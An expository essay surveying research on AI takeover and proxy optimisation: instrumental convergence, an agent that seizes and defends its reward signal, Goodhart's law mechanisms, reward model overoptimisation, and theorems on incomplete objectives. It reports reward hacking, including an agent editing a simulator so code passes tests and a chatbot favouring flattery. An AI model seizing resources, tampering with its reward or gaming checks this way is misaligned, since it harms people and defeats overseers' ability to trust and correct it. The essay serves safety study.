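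That negative result depends on which choices his models contain. Resources are useful mainly because they improve an agent's later options, so a model with no choice similar to gathering resources can't show their value. The bias towards leaving less to chance could also favor either seizing power or not seizing it. Trying to seize power leaves a lot to chance, but so does depending on people who might switch the system off.

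Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks the claim may have limited use for prediction, because we can't always say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. For example, a billion dollars gives more power to someone who wants a yacht, while a nanotechnology laboratory gives more to someone who wants molecular smileys. Tarsney thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. With that much power, an agent wouldn't have to choose between the money and the laboratory.

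When a takeover might fail, whether an AI system should attempt one depends on how its objective values additional resources. As its chance of success approaches 100% and what it gives up by trying approaches zero, trying makes sense under a much wider range of objectives, including many with a maximum achievable value.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a separate objection, arguing that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more probable. The paper concludes that neither this account nor the other it considers supports dangerous forms of instrumental convergence. This is a problem for a thesis about all possible goals. The smile counter avoids it because its objective already assigns each outcome a number, and a plan with a higher expected number serves the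 objective better.

### An agent that protects its reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent could end up taking over people's resources even if nobody gave it a goal like counting smiles. They consider an agent that plans in an unknown environment and has to learn what its goal is from the rewards it receives. For an agent that people reward when they are satisfied, the argument goes like this:

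1. The agent plans ahead to get reward, and has to work out what causes it.
2. Two explanations fit everything it has seen. Either reward depends on people being satisfied, or it depends on the reward signal arriving.
3. The agent has no strong built-in preference for the first explanation and can test the two cheaply.
4. Some action available to it would give it lasting control of the signal.
5. It is capable enough to defeat the people who would try to stop it.
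6. More resources would make its control more secure.

Turner objects to the first step, arguing that training a system with reward needn't make it seek reward. The step therefore fits agents built to plan for reward better than it fits language models.

The second step is hard to deny. Every reward the agent has received came through the signal, so, as Cohen and colleagues say, "no observation can refute" the explanation that only the signal matters. The agent might have started with a strong preference for the first explanation, perhaps because it already had human concepts. But if it sends itself a false signal for one second and still receives reward while nobody is satisfied, the first explanation's prediction was wrong.

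An agent might not care about that result. In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues studied when a reinforcement learning agent has a reason to tamper with its reward process, and found that some changes to the agent's objective can remove that reason. Machine B, which ranked plans by its current concept of a smile, has no such reason. The argument of Cohen and colleagues therefore applies to agents like Machine A, which ranked plans by the number on the counter.

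Steps 4 and 5 are about ability. *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary on the technology blog Towards AI, says that an agent limited to a few simple actions might have no way to intervene in its reward, but that internet access would open up many complex ones. It compares the contest between people and such an agent to playing Go against AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players. The comparison assumes that the agent is already that strong and has a winning move available, so it doesn't help to estimate when, or whether, a system would reach that position.

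The agent's large demand for resources comes from protecting its control of the reward signal. Suppose it has seized the signal and gives itself the maximum reward every year, but has a one-in-a-million chance each year of permanently losing control. If it cares equally about each of the next billion years, it can expect to keep control for only about a million of them, or 0.1% of what it wants. Cutting the annual risk to one in a trillion would raise this to more than 99.9%. Better defences would therefore be enormously valuable to it, even though its reward in any one year is capped.

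If the agent cares only about the next ten years, the same improvement raises its expected total by about 0.0005%. Even a small risk in acquiring the defences could outweigh that gain, so how far ahead the agent looks matters as much as the ceiling. Cohen and colleagues discuss *myopia*, which means caring only about the near future, as one possible way to avoid the problem, though they have concerns about every approach they consider.

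A long horizon also changes the earlier gamble. A system that cared about the next billion years wouldn't expect 0.95 of its top score if it left people in charge, because they would probably replace it within a few years. It would therefore have almost nothing to lose by trying to take over.

This agent would use matter and energy for defences, repairs and spare power supplies to protect a reward signal, and might need no smileys. The results for people could be just as bad. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, an account of the paper, reports the conclusion that such an agent would outcompete people for resources like energy and leave none for growing food. In an article for The Decoder, the researchers wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

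### The scores that training uses

An objective that counts approvals without limit over all time supports premise 3 most directly, because every additional piece of matter can become another artefact. An objective with a ceiling can also lead to vast resource use if it rewards keeping the top score for a very long time, or if the ceiling is so high that only astronomical resources can approach it. If the ceiling is low and the horizon is short, the system soon has little to gain, and even a modest risk gives it a reason to stop.

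The scores used in present training don't obviously resemble an unlimited count. RLHF maximises the average score of the model's answers, which doesn't rise just because there are more answers. Automatic checkers for code and mathematics often give a simple pass or fail, so a correct answer already gets the top score. The training algorithm also scores one episode at a time. A system whose objective was exactly one of these scores might use extra computing power to improve its current answer, but it would have no reason to use a galaxy's resources to create approvers.

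However, training doesn't necessarily make a system value the exact score. The system might instead learn to value approval in general, and the training formula doesn't determine whether it would then seek approval for one answer, approval for as long as it runs, or as much approval as the universe can hold. The first two goals would seldom lead it to seek resources beyond Earth, but the third would. Even a weak drive for unlimited approval could have this effect if the system had the power to act on it, because an unlimited drive can outweigh drives that can be satisfied.

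## Why does a good measure of approval fail when it is pushed hard?

A system with an unlimited drive for approval could still be good for people if its proxy kept tracking what they wanted. But a proxy can track this well on ordinary answers and fail on the unusual ones that a strong search finds. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, in work on monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives his original wording, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the better-known version to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote that a measure stops being good once people make it a target.

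### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a measure can fail when it is pushed hard. They call the simplest *regressional*. Any inexact measure contains some error, so choosing the highest scores also favors errors that raise the score. If a developer collects one rating for each of a thousand answers and keeps the top-rated one, that answer is probably good, but it probably also went to a generous rater.

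In the *extremal* case, very high scores come from conditions unlike those in which anyone checked the measure. A broader smile usually means a happier person, but the broadest smile might belong to someone with tetanus, which can lock the face into a grin. Sometimes the measure was a simplification that worked only for ordinary scores. In other cases, the relationship between the measure and what it stands for changes beyond some point, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge was built to record.

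In the *causal* mechanism, acting on the measure, or on something connected with it, breaks its link to the goal. Happy guests give a hotel good ratings, but the hotel doesn't make anyone happier by writing the ratings itself. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades. They point out that this can happen even if the person understands perfectly how the measure and the goal are related.

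The *adversarial* mechanism needs a second agent with goals of its own. According to a story that may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill for the reward. Online sellers who buy five-star reviews exploit an approval proxy in much the same way.

The smiley-face scenario and its variants involve several of these mechanisms. A molecular smiley is an extremal case, because the recogniser was trained on nothing like it, and seizing the smile counter is a causal one. Yudkowsky's young system, as described by the commenter under *Magical Categories*, is adversarial, because it pleases its programmers only while it depends on them. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional mechanism the most fundamental, because it affects every inexact measure, but it does surprisingly little harm on its own.

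### When true value keeps rising

Suppose an answer's score is the sum of five independent factors that all vary by the same amount. Four of them are part of the answer's true value, say accuracy, clarity, relevance and tone. The fifth is the rater's mood, which is error. If an answer scores 10 points above average, each factor contributed 2 of those points on average, because the mathematics treats all five alike. The answer's expected true value is therefore 8 points above average, and the other 2 points come from the rater's mood.

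The variance of a quantity measures how widely it spreads, and the variances of independent contributions add up. In this example true value has a variance of 4 and error a variance of 1, so true value gets 4/5 of the score. Now let T be true value and N be error, both measured from their averages, and let the score be s = T + N. If T and N are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves), the same reasoning works for any two variances, because you can split a normal variable into equal, independent normal pieces. The result is

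expected T, given score s = s × var(T) / (var(T) + var(N))

If true value has a variance of 4 and the score's error has a variance of 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers would score about 7.2 points above average and have an expected true value of 5.8. The highest-scoring of a million would score about 10.9 and have an expected true value of 8.7. The gap between score and true value is larger, but the answer is still better.

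*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves a version of this formula and draws the same conclusion. If regressional error of this kind were the only problem, true value would always rise with the proxy. A system that maximised such a proxy would disappoint people slightly but keep giving them more of what they wanted.

### When errors have heavy tails

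This reassuring result depends on very large errors being extremely rare. If errors follow a normal distribution, one above six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than one above three. If they follow a *power law*, doubling the size of an error might make it only eight times rarer, so a long enough search will find some enormous ones. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

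In a hypothetical case, the true values of answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a reward model usually scores them almost exactly right. One answer in a million contains an odd string that adds between 10 and 1,000 points to its score. A search through 100 answers will almost certainly miss these strings, and the winner will have a true value of about 0.99. A search through ten million will find about ten of them, and the answer with the largest bonus will win. Because the bonus is unrelated to quality, the winner's expected true value is about 0.5, the same as that of an answer picked at random.

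El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out what happens for several combinations of true value and error:

| True value | Error | As selection becomes stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | True value keeps rising |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential (large errors are rare, but less so than under a normal distribution) | True value rises, then levels off |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | True value rises, then falls back to the average |
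| Power law | Power law with a much thinner tail than true value | The proxy remains an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail than true value | Among top scorers, a higher score tends to mean lower true value |
| No lower limit | Heavier tails for worse options | True value can fall without limit |

They call it a *weak* Goodhart's law when further optimisation becomes useless and a *strong* one when it becomes harmful.

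In the first five rows, error is independent of true value. A better option is therefore always at least as likely to score above a given cutoff as a worse one, so accepting only options above the cutoff can't do worse, on average, than choosing at random. It could do worse only if the large errors fell mainly on bad options.

The last row describes such a case. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, so by those two tests the proxy is equally reliable everywhere. But extreme errors are more common among worse options, so the expected true value falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. A smile recogniser might have a similar weakness if its largest errors involve objects unlike its training data, since most such objects contain nobody who could be happy.

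Even a proxy that correlates highly with true value can fail under strong selection. When a proxy's errors follow a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% of options could be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose user's tastes drift towards whatever it has already shown them. The test used to choose a system underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate systems, estimated and actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, but the system with the highest estimated satisfaction had an actual satisfaction of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best candidate. They don't regard this simple model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows how selecting by a proxy that worked well for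 most candidates could result in a terrible choice.

### A rare answer with the highest score

A proxy can also fail because of a single output. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt. True acceptability is the probability that an answer is acceptable. The proxy score is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature that raters happened to reward:

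| Answer | How often the model gives it before RLHF | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The proxy gives its highest score to C, the least acceptable answer. A developer who checked the proxy on typical answers would have little reason to suspect this, because it correctly ranks A above B, and those two make up 98% of what the model writes.

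When RLHF trains this model, β again sets the cost of moving away from the original one. The best the model can do is to give each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(score/β), so a smaller β means more *optimisation pressure*, or a stronger search for high scores. Putting several values of β into the formula gives these results:

| β | Share of answers that are C | Average proxy score | Average true acceptability |
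|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.04 | 6% | 0.617 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.401 |

The proxy score rises with each row of the table, while true acceptability rises and then falls sharply. At first, training mostly replaces B with A, and A is better by both standards. Once B has almost disappeared, the only way to raise the score is to replace A with C, which gains 0.02 points on the proxy but loses 0.5 in true acceptability.

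Gans chose the numbers to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often a real reward model has an answer like C. They do show why early success is a poor guide to the effect of further training. A developer who stopped at a β of 0.04 would have seen both quantities improve and might reasonably have expected more training to help.

### The geometry of a turning point

True reward can fall even if no output is rare or strange. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain why this happens in Markov decision processes, the models of states and actions in which Turner and colleagues studied power. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later actions less weight. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in space, and the points for all policies fill a shape with flat sides. A reward function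 is a direction in that space, and the further a policy lies in that direction, the more reward it earns.

Suppose a chatbot has up to ten hours a day to divide between solving users' problems and flattering them. An hour of problem-solving is really worth three points to users, and an hour of flattery is worth one. But they rate an hour of problem-solving at one point and an hour of flattery at two.

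Suppose training starts with zero hours of both problem-solving and flattery, and always moves in the direction that raises ratings fastest. It will add two hours of flattery for every hour of problem-solving. Ratings and true value both rise until the ten hours run out, when the chatbot spends about 3.3 hours on problems and 6.7 on flattery, and both measures equal 16.7. After that, training can raise ratings only by replacing problem-solving with flattery. Once all ten hours go to flattery, ratings have risen to 20 and true value has fallen to 10. Ten hours of problem-solving would have produced a true value of 30.

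In this example, the ratings and the true reward point in directions 45 degrees apart. At any angle below 90 degrees, training on the ratings raises the true reward at first, provided it starts away from the limits. Once training reaches a limit, the outcome depends on which way the ratings then push the chatbot. If the ratings had given two points for problem-solving and one for flattery, the angle would have been about 8 degrees, and the chatbot would have ended up spending all ten hours on problems.

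Real tasks have many such limits, and training may change direction at each one. Karwowski and colleagues show that if training always takes the steepest available path, it turns further from the proxy's own direction after each limit. This makes a fall in true reward more likely as optimisation pressure increases.

The researchers tested the idea in small simulated worlds with randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, and the effect was milder for agents that gave most weight to near-term reward. The percentage depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often human ratings would fail. If developers know how large the angle between the two rewards could be, they can stop training before any fall, but in these experiments stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average.

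### An early measurement in language models

Gao and colleagues looked for the turning point in language models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, which are now several generations old. Tracking true approval throughout training would have required many new human judgements, which are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

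They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other, *best-of-n*, has the language model write n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far either method had moved the model, they used the square root of D, the same measure of movement as in the RLHF formula. If d is that distance, the curves that fitted the gold score were

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

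reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The researchers estimated the constants a and b from the data, separately for each method. The a term represents the steady gain from optimisation, and the b term represents the loss that eventually overtakes it. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose this curve from experiments with n up to 1,000, then ran another with n up to 60,000 and found that the curve still predicted the results accurately.

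Larger proxy models lost less to over-optimisation, and more training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion weights gained less from optimisation against the proxy than one with 1.2 billion, because it performed better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. This is some evidence against the idea that a more capable model always exploits its proxy more, though it comes from only two model sizes.

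Gao and colleagues thought the fall in the gold score was mainly extremal. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy might keep rewarding length after extra length had stopped being useful. They had seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for systems that could.

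The reinforcement learning curve partly supports Hibbard's idea that a machine should keep relearning what people want. If developers train a new reward model on fresh judgements in each of k equal stages, the final gold score should be higher by b·d·log k. This estimate assumes that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up. The extra learning would reduce the losses in the b term but not the regressional error in the a term.

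The main limitation is that the "true" preference in these experiments was another model's output. Gao and colleagues measured how far a proxy diverged from a larger "gold" model with the same basic design, so their results leave out any difference between the gold model and what people wanted. Human judgements can also be wrong. In an earlier experiment they cite, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model that had learned the same mistake from people would have scored this as a success.

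### More realistic errors, and a limit on the loss

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines three strengths of the effect without assuming that error is independent of true value or that the system uses a particular learning method. This suits approval proxies better than the simpler models do, because a recogniser's errors probably depend on its input.

The same failure can occur with a score that has nothing to do with approval. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI research agent that had to sort items into a hierarchy of clusters and improve a measure of how coherent the clusters were. The agent found that it could raise the score by making more and smaller clusters. The lower levels broke down into clusters of one item each, which made the hierarchy useless. Its developers restricted the number of levels and added another measure of usability.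 These changes blocked this way of raising the score, but in 15 runs and more than 150 iterations, the agent never met all three criteria at once.

Maximising a proxy is provably safe to within a known margin if the proxy's error has a known limit that holds for every policy the system could choose. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers a proxy whose error never exceeds ε. The policy with the highest proxy score is then at most 2ε worse than the truly best one, because the proxy can underrate the best policy by at most ε and overrate the chosen one by at most ε. If ratings run from 0 to 1 and are never wrong by more than 0.05, the chosen policy is at most 0.1 worse than the best one.

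The bound has to cover every available policy, including those that nobody has tested. In Gans's example, the largest error is 0.28, for answer A, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.56. The actual loss from choosing C instead of A is 0.5. A developer who had checked only how well the proxy ranked A and B would have expected no loss.

The size of a proxy's error doesn't determine how much harm follows. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, proxy failure alone does not establish an existential outcome, one that threatens humanity's survival or future. The users in Gans's example get an answer that is acceptable only 40% of the time, and the over-optimised models in Gao and colleagues' experiments wrote worse text. El-Mhamdi and Hoang did find an unlimited loss, but they assumed that true value had no lower limit and that extreme errors were most common among the worst options.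 A failed proxy leads to disaster only if the system can bring about a disastrous outcome and the proxy scores that outcome above all the safer ones.

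## When does a failed proxy cost everything else?

Even a proxy that measured approval perfectly could lead a system to disaster, because people need many things besides approval. Under premise 5, the system's objective gives those other things no weight, or too little to protect them. How much people lose depends on whether producing more approval uses up resources that those things require, and on how much people need them.

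### One budget for everything people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of an incomplete objective. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world and always want more of each. The attributes draw on shared resources, so once those run out, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. The designers give a machine a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine gradually changes the world to raise the proxy.

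Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute included in the proxy, and get a higher score.

Suppose people have 100 units of resources. Let s be the units that go into approval signals, and h the units that go into everything else, such as food, health and friendship. The proxy is s. The true value is √s + √h, which gives both the same importance and diminishing returns, since the first unit of either adds as much as the next three. The table also shows what happens if natural logarithms replace the square roots:

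| Approval signals (s) | Everything else (h) | True value, √s + √h | True value, ln s + ln h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| 99.9999 | 0.0001 | 10.0 | −4.6 |

If a machine starts at s = 10 and keeps raising s, people benefit until s reaches 50. Further increases harm them, and beyond 90 they are worse off than at the start. With square roots, true value falls only to 10 when s reaches 100, because people still get something from all that approval. With logarithms, the loss has no limit. Each time h shrinks to a tenth of its previous value, true value falls by about another 2.3 points, while s barely changes.

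The best split is 50–50 in both versions, and the machine does the same thing in both. The versions differ in how much the last few units of everything else matter to people. Logarithms describe this better if h stands for something like air or food, which no amount of approval can replace.

### When the loss has no limit

The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which true value eventually falls below any given level. For every level of true value, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a *compact* set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than that level. At least one omitted attribute must also have a low enough minimum that things can get very bad before the machine can reduce it no further.

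Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the set is compact under three conditions. First, true value and resource use are both sums of separate contributions from each attribute. Second, each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources. Third, the value gained per unit of resources never rises as an attribute grows, and eventually shrinks towards zero. Under these conditions, the machine keeps giving up attributes that are becoming more valuable per unit of resources to increase attributes that are becoming less valuable.

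"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a website whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because well-being is much harder to measure. As the machine raises those two equally, the total climbs to 20, with all four at 5, and then falls to about 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to zero. In the paper's simulations, true value eventually fell whichever two attributes the proxy contained.

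### Can a floor protect people?

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts that omitted attributes end at their floors but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for judging whether this does harm, partly because it is too weak. He considers a world with two features, happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y, neither feature can go below zero, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. A machine that maximises happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. If both features started at 3, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If both started at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, but in the second, beauty reaches zero before the machine has done any net harm.

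Neth also considers compactness too strong, because it excludes any true value with a lower limit. Proxies can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. In the square-root example, nothing can be worth less than zero, but the machine still leaves people worse off than they were.

He proposes a condition, *Actual Balance*, which holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today and every attainable state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. If the condition holds, maximising the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they are now, whether or not true value has a lower limit. The condition only requires ranking states as better or worse, not measuring value on a precise scale.

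Actual Balance holds in the 100-unit example, because no state without h is worth more than 10 and people start with 12.6. But whether it holds depends on the total amount of resources. Suppose the machine opens up a supply of a million units and spends them all on s. The square-root formula then gives a true value of 1,000, which implies that people with no food, health or friends are far better off than before because they have so much approval.

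The formula behind that result favors the proxy, because it counts every unit of s as something people really want. A galaxy of smiley faces provides no real approval, so both terms would be close to zero. If true value were √(s × h) instead, it would be zero whenever h was zero, however much approval the machine produced. Actual Balance is easy to accept in the smiley-face scenario, because h includes what keeps people alive, and people must be alive to benefit from approval.

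### What a small weight can save

Both arguments assume that the objective omits something entirely. Suppose instead that the machine maximises √s + w√h, where w is the weight it gives to everything else. It does best when h = w²s. With 100 units and a weight of 0.5, it leaves 20 units for h, and true value is 13.4, which is better than the starting point. With a weight of 0.1, it leaves only one unit, and true value drops to 10.9.

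The shape of the objective matters as well as the weight. A machine that maximises s + 0.5h puts nothing into h, because a unit of resources put into s always adds twice as much to the total. Yudkowsky's point to Hibbard about smiley faces outweighing frowns likewise depends on each further smiley face adding as much as the first.

With diminishing returns, even a small weight on h can be enough to protect people if resources are plentiful. A machine that gives h a weight of 0.1 and has a million units would leave about 9,900 of them for h, more than a hundred times what people had at the start. So premise 5 can fail even for a system that gives people very little weight, provided the first units of what people need add much more to its objective than further approval does. This would do little to protect people if the machine measured h by a poor proxy, such as a count of living bodies.

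A machine might also preserve things its objective omits because it needs them to achieve that objective. In the 100-unit example, suppose each unit of approval requires a unit of everything else, because starving people give little approval. A machine that maximizes only s then does best by setting both to 50, which is also the best outcome for people. The model's assumption that lowering any attribute always frees resources for the others rules this out. That assumption becomes realistic once the machine can counterfeit approval (premise 2).

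### How much would designers have to specify?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues for the much broader conclusion that virtually any fixed outcome-based objective leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. An *outcome-based objective* scores the resulting state of the world and ignores how the agent got there.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that manages the software of an energy grid. The agent is scored on the number of power cuts and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most power cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. Its score improves, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. Designers could forbid both tricks once they knew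 about them, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

One definition of catastrophe compares two machines that contain no information about what people want. A robot run by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximised a randomly chosen function of its camera images would rearrange the world to get high-scoring images, and the result might look nothing like the world people live in.

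The *contemporary value* is the best expected true value an agent can achieve with a policy chosen without any information about its environment or the designers' wishes. The *primordial value* is the best expected true value from fully optimising an objective chosen without that information. Marklund and colleagues expect the primordial value to be far lower. They set a safety threshold between the two and count any performance below it as catastrophic. Catastrophe in this sense need not involve deaths. With the threshold at the contemporary value, anything worse than the fallen robot is catastrophic.

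A toy case illustrates the main idea of the proof. Suppose there are a million possible environments, each with a different set of attainable outcomes. One outcome in a hundred is good and worth 1, while the rest are worth 0. The designers have to fix the objective before anyone knows which environment is real. The agent then learns which one it is in and brings about the attainable outcome that scores highest on the objective. For the average result to reach 0.5, the objective has to give a good outcome the highest score in half of the environments.

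The designers therefore have to supply some information for each environment. One outcome in a hundred is good, so picking out a good one with certainty would take about 6.6 bits, because 2^6.6 is about 100. Succeeding half the time takes about 2.3 bits per environment, or about 2.3 million bits for a million environments.

The general result, which the paper calls Theorem 1, is

I(r⋆; r̃) ≥ (1/p) × D(V ‖ b)

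As before, r⋆ is what the designers want and r̃ is the proxy. I(r⋆; r̃) is the number of bits of information that the proxy carries about what they want. V is the safety threshold, and b is a baseline equal to the primordial value plus half of its standard deviation. The attainability p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the possible environments, for whichever outcome has the highest chance. The last factor is

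D(V ‖ b) = V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, D is about 2.33 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy must carry at least 2.33 million bits, which is about 290 kilobytes. The next table keeps the threshold at 0.5 and changes the other two numbers:

| Attainability (p) | Baseline (b) | Least information a safe proxy must carry |
|---|---|---|
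| One in a million | 0.01 | 290 kilobytes |
| One in a million | One in a trillion | 2.4 megabytes |
| One in a trillion | 0.01 | 290 gigabytes |
| One in a trillion | One in a trillion | 2.4 terabytes |

A short novel takes up about 290 kilobytes as plain text, so the amount of information in the first row would not be hard to supply in itself. It would be harder if designers conveyed everything through human choices between two answers. Each choice supplies at most one bit, so they would need at least 2.3 million choices, compared with the 100,000 labelled pairs in Gao and colleagues' experiments. These figures are minimums, and a proxy could carry far more information than the bound requires and still be unsafe if that information was about the wrong things.

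### Where the very large numbers come from

Marklund and colleagues' strong conclusion requires much smaller values of p and b than those in the first row, and they argue that real tasks have such values. For the coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, and specifying one record might take terabytes. Any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, so the objective needs to list perhaps millions or billions of alternatives. Specifying them all could take millions of terabytes of information about what people want, which nobody could supply.

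The terabyte figure is the weaker half of this argument. D grows only with the logarithm of 1/b, so for D to reach one terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the baseline b would have to be about one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. The share of good records may be that small among all possible strings of data, because nearly all long strings are meaningless noise, but it may be enormously higher among the records the agent could actually bring about. The agent can't make its users send noise, and the world's regularities rule out most of the other strings too.

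The theorem rules out this possibility by assuming no relationship between which outcomes are attainable and which are good. In effect, it requires the designers to supply information that the environment already provides.

The theorem also requires that, apart from reflecting what the designers want, the proxy contains no information about the environment, so the designers in the toy case have to prepare for all million environments. If they knew which one was real, 2.3 bits would be enough. The paper applies its results to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines", but developers now often build reward models from language models, which have learned a great deal about the actual world from text. Such a reward model doesn't need to handle a million different worlds equally well, but it does need to handle whatever the agent might discover or invent after the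 designers have fixed the objective, which could be a lot if the agent is very capable.

### Similar outcomes usually have similar value

Theorem 1 also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. If the designers say that one outcome is good, the agent learns nothing about another that differs by one character in a log file. Nothing could learn to recognise a smile under this assumption, because a label on one photograph would give no information about any other. Real learners assume that similar things belong together, so the argument has the same limitation as Yudkowsky's count of the ways to sort black-and-white images.

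Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer a second theorem. They divide the outcomes into groups so that all outcomes in a group have exactly the same value, while the values of different groups are independent. The agent can then generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. The bound has the same form as before, except that p is now the chance of reaching the most attainable group.

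Generalisation helps only if groups of outcomes are easier to reach than single outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that they may not be. They consider an environment in which each policy leads to one definite outcome, and suppose that similar outcomes are about equally attainable. In the extreme case, an agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none. The chance of reaching the group is then the same as the chance of reaching any given member, so the bound is as large as it was without generalisation.

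That assumption looks wrong for their own example. Imagine a thousand equally good records that differ only in which prompts users send next week. In any one environment the users send one set of prompts, so the agent can reach only one of the thousand. If all the sets of prompts are equally likely, each record has an attainability of one in a thousand, but the agent can always reach some record in the group. With the threshold and baseline used above, the bound would be about 2,300 bits for single outcomes and about 2.3 bits for groups.

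The second theorem leaves open the possibility that generalisation helps, because its bound is large only if even the broadest group of outcomes with the same value is hard to reach. An obvious candidate for an easy group is the outcomes in which the agent changes very little and life goes on, which an agent could reach in almost any environment. Telling an agent that these outcomes are acceptable might take very little information, but an agent that always chose them would be of little use.

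The independence assumption is more plausible for outcomes unlike anything people have dealt with before. Knowing that people like parks and dislike famine may be little help in predicting how they would judge a million altered copies of themselves. A maximiser would also search such outcomes and might find its highest scores there.

### Could a system learn what nobody listed?

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, designers choose which attributes to put in the proxy, and any they forget get no weight. That fits a hand-written objective, but an AI model trained on human writing learns about food, friendship and freedom without anyone listing them. If a developer used such a model to judge whole outcomes, it would probably give a low score to a world full of approval signals where everyone had starved. Barnett's argument about GPT-4 and Grace's about realistic faces both support this.

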